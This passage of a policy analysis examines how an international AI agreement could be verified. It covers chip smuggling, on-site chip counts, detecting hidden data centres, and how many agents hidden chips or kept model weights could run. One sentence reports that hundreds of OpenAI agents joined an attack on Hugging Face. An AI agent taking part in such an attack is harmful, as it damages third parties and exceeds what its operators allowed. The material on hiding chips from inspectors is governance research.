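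China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Differences in how the two countries classify goods might explain part of the gap. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

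The smuggling figures should make an American negotiator wary of China's declaration, because the chips are already in China and American sales records do not show who has them. Beijing could find many of them if it wanted to, since selling the banned chips is legal inside China and their owners would have little to fear from Chinese law if they registered. For a Chinese negotiator, the figures show only that private dealers could evade a government that was trying to stop them. A leading power that wanted to hide its own chips would have the help of its police and customs service.

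### Counting chips on site

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre directly, and they don't need to look at every one. If 1 per cent of the racks at a site held undeclared chips, a random check of 300 racks would find at least one of those racks about 95 per cent of the time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a single discrepancy is enough to expose cheating that depends on secrecy.

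Sampling works only for the rooms that inspectors can enter. Baker therefore recommended counting the chips in a declared site's server rooms and also inspecting the parts of the site that supposedly contain none. Satellites could watch for undeclared construction.

Electricity use provides a separate check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips do. If the declared chips at a site should need about 10 megawatts and the meter shows 14, the operator would need to explain the difference. This would catch a large discrepancy, but a few hundred extra chips would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in cooling and workload. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose power meters and other sensors for this purpose, though they say nobody can yet predict the power use of a given AI workload well enough.

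### Searching for undeclared sites

Chips at an undeclared site are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* examined what can be observed from outside buildings of different sizes, assuming nobody tried to disguise them.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, all of which it must get rid of as heat. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling towers would be conspicuous, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every example above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis, and four is a tiny sample.

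Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, an estimate the paper considers likely to be too low. Inspectors could visit all of them within a few years. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. Factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so a steady load doesn't prove that a site is a data centre. Inspectors might have to visit those sites too, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter.

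As chips become more efficient, a site can hide more computing power without drawing more electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts and 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents two years later. Power per H100-equivalent therefore fell from about 2 kilowatts to 1.1. At those rates, a site just below 10 megawatts could hold around 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 9,000 in 2025. Searches for power use or heat will miss increasing amounts of computing power unless their methods improve as quickly as the hardware.

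*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could fully rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state had deliberately hidden, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. The paper relies on public methods, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

People may be a better source of evidence than satellite images. Baker and colleagues treat the images as a less robust supplement to whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence services. Those three methods need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, engineers and suppliers, while a room with 100 may need only a handful of people. In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly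 expect intelligence and satellites to show the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power, but not what it computes. They think the rest requires the inspected state's cooperation.

Once inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock will shrink over time as chips fail, because the cheat cannot easily replace them.

### Destroying or storing the surplus

Chips that the leader gives up must never return to use. Inspectors can match serial numbers and watch the chips being shredded, which is probably the most reliable step in the procedure. Its main weakness is that some chips fail or are retired before inspectors see them. If this happened to 5 per cent of a million chips each year, and owners could strike them off the list themselves, 50,000 chips a year would leave the count without inspection, more than twice the 20,000 in a 2 per cent error. Scher and colleagues suggest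 that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that they can certify their destruction and prevent repairs.

Storage is cheaper and easier to reverse. Inspectors can seal a warehouse and check that it has neither the power supply nor the cooling to run the chips inside. Baker suggests comparing such buildings with their design plans and inspecting them for undeclared equipment, to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre. But because storage is easy to reverse, a state that abandoned the agreement could break the seals and run its chips again as soon as it had moved them.

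### What a 2 per cent error allows

Suppose a leader declares one million H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and the count is accurate to within 2 per cent. Up to 20,000 chips could be missing from the count. An H100 that works 40 per cent of the time does about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a year, so a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 40,000 chip-years, or two years on 20,000 chips.

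A run of that size is realistic. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes to between 33,000 and 50,000 chip-years if each chip was as fast as an H100. OpenAI's newest chips are faster, so the true figure is probably higher. This table shows how long a run would take for different errors and sizes.

| Missing from a declared million | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
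|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (0.5 per cent) | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 20,000 (2 per cent) | 10 weeks | 2 years | 20 years |
| 50,000 (5 per cent) | 4 weeks | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 (10 per cent) | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |

The accuracy inspectors need in their chip count depends heavily on how much computing a dangerous model takes, which nobody knows. If it takes ten times as much as Astra's training run, even a 10 per cent error leaves years of warning, but if it takes a tenth of that, an error of half a per cent leaves less than a year.

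The times in the table assume that the cheat already knows how to train the model. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A hidden team trying to go beyond the frontier would also have to run many such experiments on its 20,000 chips. A team repeating a run that its own company had already completed could skip most of them.

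Better algorithms, by contrast, would help a cheat. If they keep cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a cheat who waited a year before starting would need only about 13,000 chip-years. The work would finish 20 months after the wait began, four months sooner than if it had started at once.

The example also understates how many chips the leader would have. If the United States had 72 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, it had about 14 million. Inspectors who missed 2 per cent of them would miss nearly 290,000, enough to finish the same run in seven weeks. If they missed 2 per cent of China's roughly 2 million, the 40,000 missing chips would take a year to finish it. To miss no more than 20,000 American chips, inspectors would have to account for all but one in 700.

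Scrapping declared chips does not reduce the number that may be hidden. If the leader with a million declared chips destroyed 99 per cent of them in front of inspectors, it would have 10,000 declared chips left and perhaps 20,000 hidden ones. Inspectors would then know about only a third of its remaining computing power.

### Training across many small sites

The 20,000 missing chips would be fairly easy to find in one place, because they would draw about 20 megawatts. If they were split among 20 sites of 1,000, each site would draw only about 1 megawatt and would look like the back of a hotel. Counting chips is therefore a much weaker check if training can be divided between sites with little loss.

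Training across distant sites is slower because the chips must keep exchanging results. If 20 sites each trained a copy of a model with a trillion weights and sent one another a byte per weight, each exchange over a link of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes. Doing this after every step would be far too slow. Researchers have reduced the traffic by letting each site take many steps alone before the sites combine their changes, though this makes training less efficient. If efficiency fell by 30 per cent, the two-year run would take nearly three years.

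Memory sets a lower limit on the size of a site. Training stores several numbers for every weight, so a trillion-weight model might need ten terabytes of working memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so each site would need at least 125 chips, unless the model were split across sites, which would make training much slower.

Public demonstrations of training on scattered computers are far smaller than a secret frontier run would be. In May 2025 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, after a stage of reinforcement learning on computers around the world. That stage suits scattered machines because most of it is inference. Harack and colleagues still think it prudent to assume that secret frontier training of this kind will work with minimal losses. On that assumption, inspectors must cover small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and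 colleagues limited their report to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so the personnel-based checks they describe would have to work at a much smaller scale to cover a site of 125 chips.

Splitting up the chips also gives inspectors more chances to find some of them. Suppose each of the 20 sites has a 5 per cent chance of discovery in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none is discovered over two years is about 13 per cent. If the yearly chance is only 1 per cent, it rises to 67 per cent. One discovery would probably expose others, since the sites would share a supplier or at least a plan. Epoch AI similarly assumes that smuggling is easier to uncover than many other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender reveals the earlier shipments.

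### How much error to accept

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced the same question when they began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. In 1960 the Americans proposed exempting underground tests below a seismic magnitude of 4.75. Later they asked for a yearly quota of visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three. The Americans lowered their request to seven, and the talks stalled.

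Better seismology had helped the Americans lower their demand, but no one could determine by measurement whether three visits were enough or seven were needed. That depended on how much a rival could gain from a few undetected tests and on how much foreign inspection, which Moscow regarded as spying, each side would accept. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty needed no inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

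An AI agreement could make the same compromise by covering only sites large enough to find, perhaps those above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such an agreement would be quick to verify, but it would give every party a reason to move work to smaller sites. Whether a rival could tolerate that depends on what it fears. A rival worried about the next generation of models might accept 20,000 missing chips, because a training run well beyond Astra's would take years on that many. But the same chips could run an existing model from the first day, so no achievable count would be good enough for a rival that fears a single attack.

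## What kept weights can do on a few chips

A leader that scraps its chips but secretly keeps its best model can still use the model if enough chips remain. Some may remain because the agreement allows them, and others because inspectors missed them. MIRI's draft would leave up to 16 chips in one place unmonitored. A thousand would fit in a building that looks like a hotel from outside, and a 2 per cent counting error could miss 20,000 chips out of a declared million. How much a rival should care about hidden copies depends on what the model could do with 16, 1,000 or 20,000 chips.

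### A trillion weights on 16 chips

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, has 1.05 trillion weights, which take up about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte each. The model fits on the 16 chips, leaving about 230 gigabytes for the temporary data stored for each conversation.

Mistral Large 4 uses only about 49 billion of its weights for any one piece of text. It is a mixture of experts, a design that divides most of a model's weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them at each step. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of similar size from Moonshot, has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them plus one that is always on, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. All the weights must be kept in memory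 because the model may need any expert next, but the chips do arithmetic on only a small share of them. Such models therefore need a lot of memory and fairly little computation.

Engineers already run models this large on 16 chips or fewer. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, gives 16 H800s as the smallest workable set-up at one byte per weight. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same memory and slower links. Discoverer runs the later K2.5 on a single machine with eight H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each.

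At the chip-year rate used in the earlier estimates of secret training runs, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the most MIRI's draft allows for a training run. Scher and colleagues put it at two years, because they assume the chips work at a lower precision, which doubles their speed, and are busy 50 per cent of the time instead of 40. A forbidden run would be very slow on either estimate. But Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold to fit their training limits, and it does not stop anyone from running an existing model.

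Kept weights can also be adapted on the same chips. The draft bans further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which 16 H100s would take two and a half to six months to reach. Fine-tuning a model for one task or removing its safeguards usually takes far less compute.

Scher and colleagues add to the problem by counting chips in H100-equivalents, which leave out memory. They accept that memory matters, but think speed matters more overall. That is reasonable for training, but an operator who wants to run an existing model first has to fit it into memory. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 16 H200s would also stay within the limit, but they have about 2,260 gigabytes of memory in total. That is enough for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the K3 file at 1,561 gigabytes. This is too much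 for 16 H100s, so in July 2026 Hyperstack ran the model on 32, at $64 an hour. The model was ready to answer questions 11 minutes after the software started.

Scher and colleagues say that the threshold might have to come down, perhaps to eight H100s. That would inconvenience a cheat but not stop it, because a trillion-weight model stored at half a byte per weight takes up about 500 gigabytes, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory.

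An operator with still fewer chips can keep some of the experts in ordinary computer memory and run part of the model on the machine's main processor. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes a system that selects, while the model runs, whether to copy an expert to the AI chip or compute it on the main processor. The system generated text 31 per cent faster on average than its strongest rival. Running a model this way is slow, but someone planning a single attack may be willing to wait.

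Smaller models need even less hardware. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and compressed versions of it on a single H100.

Inspectors would struggle to find such small sets of chips. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, or as much as three home chargers for electric cars. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and say they set the limit at 16 partly because lower limits become less and less feasible.

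### How many agents can run at once

An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself, writing text, using tools and reading the results. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long. The number of agents that a stock of chips can support is roughly:

agents = chips × tokens written per second per chip ÷ tokens written per second per agent

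One set of chips can serve many agents at the same time because it can read a weight from memory once and apply it to a batch of requests. The number of agents it can serve depends on the speed each one needs.

An H200 chip running the trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 handles 949 tokens a second when each user receives 32 a second, according to *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. The tests date from March to May 2026, with each weight stored in half a byte. In every request the model reads about 8,000 tokens and writes about 1,000.

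SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* prices its results per million total tokens, so the figure of 949 tokens a second appears to include the tokens that the model reads. If so, the model writes about a ninth of them, or 105 a second. One chip would then support about 3.3 agents that each write 32 tokens a second.

A test that Nvidia published in May supports this interpretation. Eight H200s running another large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, served 128 requests at once and wrote about eight tokens a second for each, or about 1,060 in total. Nvidia reports 1,053 tokens a second per chip, so its figure must also count the tokens the model read. At the slower speed of about eight tokens a second per agent, a chip supports 16 agents.

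The table applies the measurements to different numbers of chips. The first column of results uses Nvidia's test. The other two use SemiAnalysis's test, which recorded 655 tokens a second per chip when each user received 63 tokens a second.

| Chips left | Agents at 8 tokens a second | Agents at 32 tokens a second | Agents at 63 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 53 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 3,300 | 1,200 |
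| 10,000 | 160,000 | 33,000 | 12,000 |
| 20,000 | 320,000 | 66,000 | 23,000 |

Even eight tokens a second is about six words, faster than most people read. The figures could easily be several times too high or too low. Agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish, so a chip could support more of them than the table shows. But their histories grow much longer than 8,000 tokens, which uses more memory. A closed frontier model may be several times the size of Kimi K2.6, which would cut the numbers by about the same factor. Sixteen H100s running Mistral Large 4 at one byte per weight would probably support a few dozen agents at most, since an H100 has less memory than the chips in these tests.

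A leader that scrapped 99 per cent of a million chips would have 10,000 left. Sastry and colleagues' guess implies that these could run only 200 copies of its model, while SemiAnalysis's measurements imply about 33,000 agents. By the same measurements, the full million could have run 3.3 million agents, so the leader would still have lost 99 per cent of its capacity, but 33,000 agents would be a large workforce.

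In 2026, Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents on one of its internal platforms. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, found that roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July of that year. At 32 tokens a second each, 700 agents would need about 210 chips, and 30,000 would need about 9,100. A leader with 20,000 hidden chips could run two groups the size of Anthropic's, if all 30,000 of Anthropic's agents were working at the same time.

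Sixteen chips could not run 700 agents at once at that speed, but the agents could take turns. With 53 working at a time, the same work would take about 13 times as long. Having too few chips only delays a task that has no deadline, and an attack often has none because the attacker can choose when to strike.

If inspectors missed 2 per cent of the 14 million or so H100-equivalents in the United States, the 290,000 hidden chips could run nearly a million agents. China's entire stock of about 2 million could run 6.6 million. Beijing might tolerate a hidden American stock of that size if it kept its own chips, but not if it had also scrapped them.

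### Small sites and newer chips

Splitting chips among many small sites slows training but barely slows inference, because each site can hold its own copy of the weights. A thousand chips in 62 groups of 16 would support about as many agents as a thousand at one site. The agents could cooperate by sending each other text. Fifty-three agents each writing 32 tokens a second produce about seven kilobytes a second, which a home internet connection can carry.

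MIRI's draft would forbid this. It treats chips as one cluster if their owners network them to work together, however far apart they are. It also limits links between machines to 25 gigabits a second, but agents exchanging text would use far less than that, so inspectors would need other evidence that the groups were cooperating.

The type of chip also matters more than a count in H100-equivalents suggests. SemiAnalysis found that, on the same Kimi models, a chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system handles 8,980 tokens a second when each user receives 64 a second. The H200 handles 655 at almost the same speed per user. The newer chip therefore does nearly 14 times as much, although by arithmetic speed it counts as only about two and a half H100-equivalents. Some of the difference may come from better software, and the GB200 gets its results from a rack of 72 chips, far above the 16-chip line.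 But a leader that hid 20,000 H100-equivalents as 8,000 of these newer chips could run about 125,000 agents at that speed, against 23,000 on the older ones.

A leader allowed to choose which machines to scrap would keep the ones that run models best. If its rival worries about existing models, the two would do better to set the cuts by memory and measured inference speed as well as H100-equivalents.

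### Ord's argument about stolen weights

Since 2024, developers have increasingly improved their models' answers by letting them reason at length before replying. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that this trend somewhat lowers the value of stolen weights. His reasoning applies equally to a leading AI power that keeps its weights but loses its chips.

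Suppose models stop growing and developers get better results by spending 100 times as much computation on each task. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. At any large scale, running the model costs far more than training it did, so the theft saves little. The same chips can also do only a hundredth as many tasks.

An earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), includes a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation:

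effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

According to the rule, using ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as using five times as much compute for pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. In Forethought's example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference would perform about as well as one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

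If frontier tasks came to need 100 times as much inference, the numbers in the table would shrink accordingly. Twenty thousand chips, which can run 66,000 agents at 32 tokens a second, would do the work of 660, and 16 chips would do the work of half an agent. A leader that gave up its chips would then give up much more than the table indicates, and its hidden weights would matter less.

The argument depends on training compute levelling off while inference per task grows 100-fold. So far training compute has not levelled off. In the February 2025 version, Ord imagined a plateau at about the level of GPT-4, and by October he had moved it to GPT-5 and softened his conclusion. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took about 20 to 30 times as much computation as GPT-4.

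However, an agreement that banned large training runs would create the plateau by law, and inference per task might then keep growing. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into the methods that create frontier models, but their definition excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompting. People could keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model by running it for longer.

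Ord also values weights by the training costs a thief avoids. That makes less sense under a ban than in a race, where the thief could instead train a similar model or wait for someone to publish one. A leader that had deleted its best model under a ban could not lawfully train another, and a secret run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly Astra's size by Fithian's estimate, would take about two years on 20,000 hidden chips. A kept copy would therefore be worth far more than its training cost, even without counting the head start it would give a leader that later abandoned the agreement.

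### One hard question on 16 chips

Ord makes an exception for people who need very good results on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. They can use a great deal of inference on each task, so some weaker models that would fail with an ordinary amount of computation become good enough to be dangerous.

The exception fits a leader with 16 hidden chips very well. At about 1,700 tokens a second, the chips could generate nearly 150 million tokens a day. Ord takes 1,000 tokens as a typical answer length, so a leader that asked its kept model one question a day could use more than 100,000 times the usual number of tokens to answer it.

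Whether the extra computation would help depends on the task. Ord says that current techniques often reach a plateau, beyond which more inference achieves nothing. Developers have been increasing the amount of inference a model can use before it reaches that plateau, and OpenAI's o3 showed gains while using up to 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking is partly like this, since a model can test an attack on a copy of the target's software and try again if it fails. A plan for a biological weapon is harder to check without a laboratory, so a model that thinks for longer may only become more confident in its mistakes.

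### Falling costs and smaller models

Inference has been getting cheaper, which works against Ord's argument. SemiAnalysis estimates that running the Kimi models at about 64 tokens a second per user costs $0.52 per million tokens on the H200 and $0.06 on the GB200. If costs keep falling like that, a 100-fold rise in the inference needed for each task could soon be affordable.

Most of that saving comes with new chips. A leader with a hidden stock could not easily get them under an agreement that tracked every chip leaving the factory, so its inference would stop getting cheaper through new hardware. Better software would still help. The 31 per cent gain on mixed processors needed no new hardware, and the leader could install such an improvement on its hidden chips as soon as the designers published it. If software kept improving by 30 per cent a year, after ten years 16 chips would do the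 work of about 220 running today's software.

A second way to do more with a few chips is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In a table from Epoch AI, for example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights scored 47 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model of the same size, distilled from its much larger R1, that scored 62 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, since each question has four options.

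Ord describes a more dramatic case from the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played against itself while searching through thousands of possible continuations, then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated this many times. The full system reached a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. With the search switched off, the network alone still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Much of the ability that had first needed heavy inference was now in the weights. Ord knew of no laboratory that had made the same cycle work for language models.

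Someone with 16 chips could attempt a simple version of distillation. At 1,700 tokens a second, a kept model would take about a week to write a billion tokens of examples. Training a 32-billion-weight model on those examples would take about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or less than a day on the same chips. Nobody can say in advance whether a billion tokens would be enough, or how much of a frontier model's hacking skill a model that small would retain. The whole exercise would use a fiftieth of the computation at which MIRI's draft would require approval. If it worked, the leader could run many more agents on the same hardware.

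### Frontier ability on a gaming card

A powerful gaming computer can run models as capable as those that recently needed a data centre. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model that LG released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on the science questions, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 in December 2024.

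Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The newest model in the comparison, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, more than a year ago. The comparison covers general knowledge and reasoning, but a small model that does well on multiple-choice questions may still be much worse than a large one at a long task such as breaking into a network.

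If the trend continued under an agreement, then within about a year of a freeze a gaming card would run models as good as the ones the leader had promised to delete. Hidden weights would matter less, but for the unwelcome reason that the card's owner would not need the leader's file.

Whether this trend continued would depend on what the agreement banned. Training a new 32-billion-weight model on ten trillion tokens, the rough amount Forethought gives for a model like GPT-4, takes about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is twice the limit in MIRI's draft, which also restricts research into better training methods. Under the draft, developers could still distil into existing small models, but they could not legally use outputs from anything stronger than the best model still in use. If an agreement covered only the leader's weights, the trend would probably go on much as before, because everyone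 else could still train new small models. The same is true of an agreement that only reduced the leader's chips, because an allowance of 10,000 chips, at 40 per cent use, could complete the same training run in under a week.

### Which dangers need many agents

Some dangerous uses of AI require many agents running all the time. A leader that wanted to automate AI research would need thousands of agents, as well as chips for their experiments. If it had 20,000 hidden chips, it would have to divide them between the agents and their training runs. Attacking thousands of companies at once or writing software for an entire government would also take a large stock of chips. A rival worried about uses like these can mostly stop worrying about copies of the weights once the leader has only hundreds of chips left, declared and hidden combined, but not while it has 10,000.

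Sifting intelligence takes relatively few chips because models read much faster than they write. On SemiAnalysis's figures, 16 H200s could process about 1.3 billion tokens a day, nearly all of it reading. That would be enough to read a million intercepted messages of 1,000 tokens each and write a short note on every one. A large intelligence service collects far more, but 16 chips could monitor a foreign ministry's correspondence.

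A single intrusion takes very little compute. AISI's long hacking test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's list price. That would buy 37 hours on one H200 at about $1.23 an hour, the cost implied by SemiAnalysis's figures. Sixteen chips could therefore attempt such a test about ten times a day, if the list price covers the cost of running the model. Defenders of a real network might notice repeated attempts, but the attacker could rehearse on a private copy of the target first.

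An operation like the Hugging Face attack, with hundreds of agents that share what they find, falls between these extremes. It would take a few hundred chips at full speed or a few dozen at a slow speed. Inspectors would be unlikely to spot a site of that size from the outside.

Cuts in chips give a rival that fears a single attack almost no protection against a kept model. Any limit low enough to stop a trillion-weight model from running would also have to cover ordinary servers, and perhaps gaming computers after some distillation. The rival would face part of this danger even if the leader deleted all its weights, because anyone with 16 H200s can already download and run Kimi K3. A kept copy adds to the danger only if it can do things that the best open-weight model cannot. If those include a jump in hacking ability like the one Mythos Preview made in April, the leader could still use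 that ability on 16 chips after scrapping all the others.

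## How fast a leader could recover from each surrender

A leading AI power could give up its chips or its model weights in good faith and still return to the race later, perhaps after a change of government. How much warning its rivals would get depends on how long it takes to replace what it gave up. Suppose two leaders each start with a million H100-equivalents and one model the size of GPT-6 Astra. One deletes its model, the other scraps its chips, and both later break the agreement.

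### Training the deleted model again

The first leader has to repeat the training run. OpenAI has not published how long Astra's took. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 graphics processors, but he gives no duration. Fithian, an outsider, estimated four to six months in his interview with Nautilus. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without citing a source. It puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, at rental prices of $2.50 to $3.50 per processor per hour.

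The general trend supports Fithian. Epoch AI found that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can use better chips and algorithms. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that limit in May 2027. At the same growth rate, a run that ended in the summer of 2026 would have taken about six and a half months. The May 2027 date is very uncertain (the 90 per cent interval is August 2025 to September 2029), but four to six months is a reasonable working figure.

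Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says OpenAI's processors were Grace Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Each counts as about two and a half H100s, so the run used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s and took 83,000 to 125,000 H100-years. That is roughly 1.1 to 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, two to three times the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in July as the largest known run. The earlier estimate of two years for secretly repeating Astra on 20,000 hidden H100s counted each of OpenAI's processors as one H100. At their real speed, the repeat would take four to six years.

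The first leader has a million chips and no need for secrecy, so it could repeat the run on a quarter of them while the rest served customers. A single site might be enough, since Epoch AI estimated Stargate Abilene, the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra, at about a million H100-equivalents in July. The run might take two to three months on half a million chips, though large runs rarely speed up in proportion to the hardware.

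The final run is also a small part of what a frontier model costs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, developing GPT-5 probably took more computation than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller, because OpenAI spent so much on experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Infobae's figure for Astra's run is at most a ninth of the 2025 projection. A leader that deletes the weights keeps the results of its experiments, the code, the cleaned data and the logs.

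Repeating the training run might be harder if it had relied on other models that were also deleted. Astra was the first OpenAI model for which earlier models "played a substantial role" in training, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If the agreement covered those earlier models too, the leader would have to retrain them first or make do with the best open-weight model. Negotiators could also demand that the leader delete any training data the banned models had written. But a dataset is an ordinary file, so its deletion would be as hard to prove as that of the weights.

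Release dates overstate the delay. Brockman says GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, and OpenAI held it back for about six months before launching it in March 2023. A leader that had abandoned an agreement could use its model internally as soon as it ran and skip most of the safety testing.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

If the first leader waits before breaking the agreement, better algorithms may make the repeat run much smaller, though estimates of how much smaller differ widely. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, on which Scher and colleagues rely, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimated about sixfold in 2025, and a MIRI researcher who looked at models from 2023 to 2025 estimated 16-fold to 60-fold.

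These estimates measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out nearly all the recent gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages. The 2025 estimate covers general ability. It uses 12 models from Meta's Llama families to estimate how much ability rises with computation alone, and counts any further improvement across the industry as the result of better algorithms. It excludes models known to be distilled from others, because their makers in effect borrowed computation from the stronger model.

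The MIRI researcher estimated how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. For each score on an index of general ability, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training computation. The computation needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B came out seven and a half months after the company's larger Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and took about a tenth of the computation to train. At that pace, the computation needed would fall about 40-fold in a year.

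Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, since a follower can distil from the leader and knows that the goal is reachable. But some of the measured gain comes from sources other than better training. Newer models make up for smaller training runs with more inference, and their developers may have tuned them to the tests. The method is also very sensitive to individual models. The yearly rate was about twofold at one score and almost 30,000-fold at another. A critic who called the approach unreliable still thought threefold was too low for catching up, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year. The researcher forecast 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

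The table shows what each rate would do to a five-month run if the leader waited one year and used the same chips.

| Yearly fall in computation | What the estimate covers | Length of the run a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 7 weeks |
| 6-fold | General ability, without distilled models | 25 days |
| 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 | 3 to 10 days |

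A leader that retrains its own deleted model is catching up with its former self, but the last row applies only if it can distil from stronger models. If the agreement had removed those models everywhere, the first two rows would be better guides. Restrictions on research would slow all three rates, though a single breakthrough could suddenly undermine them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate.

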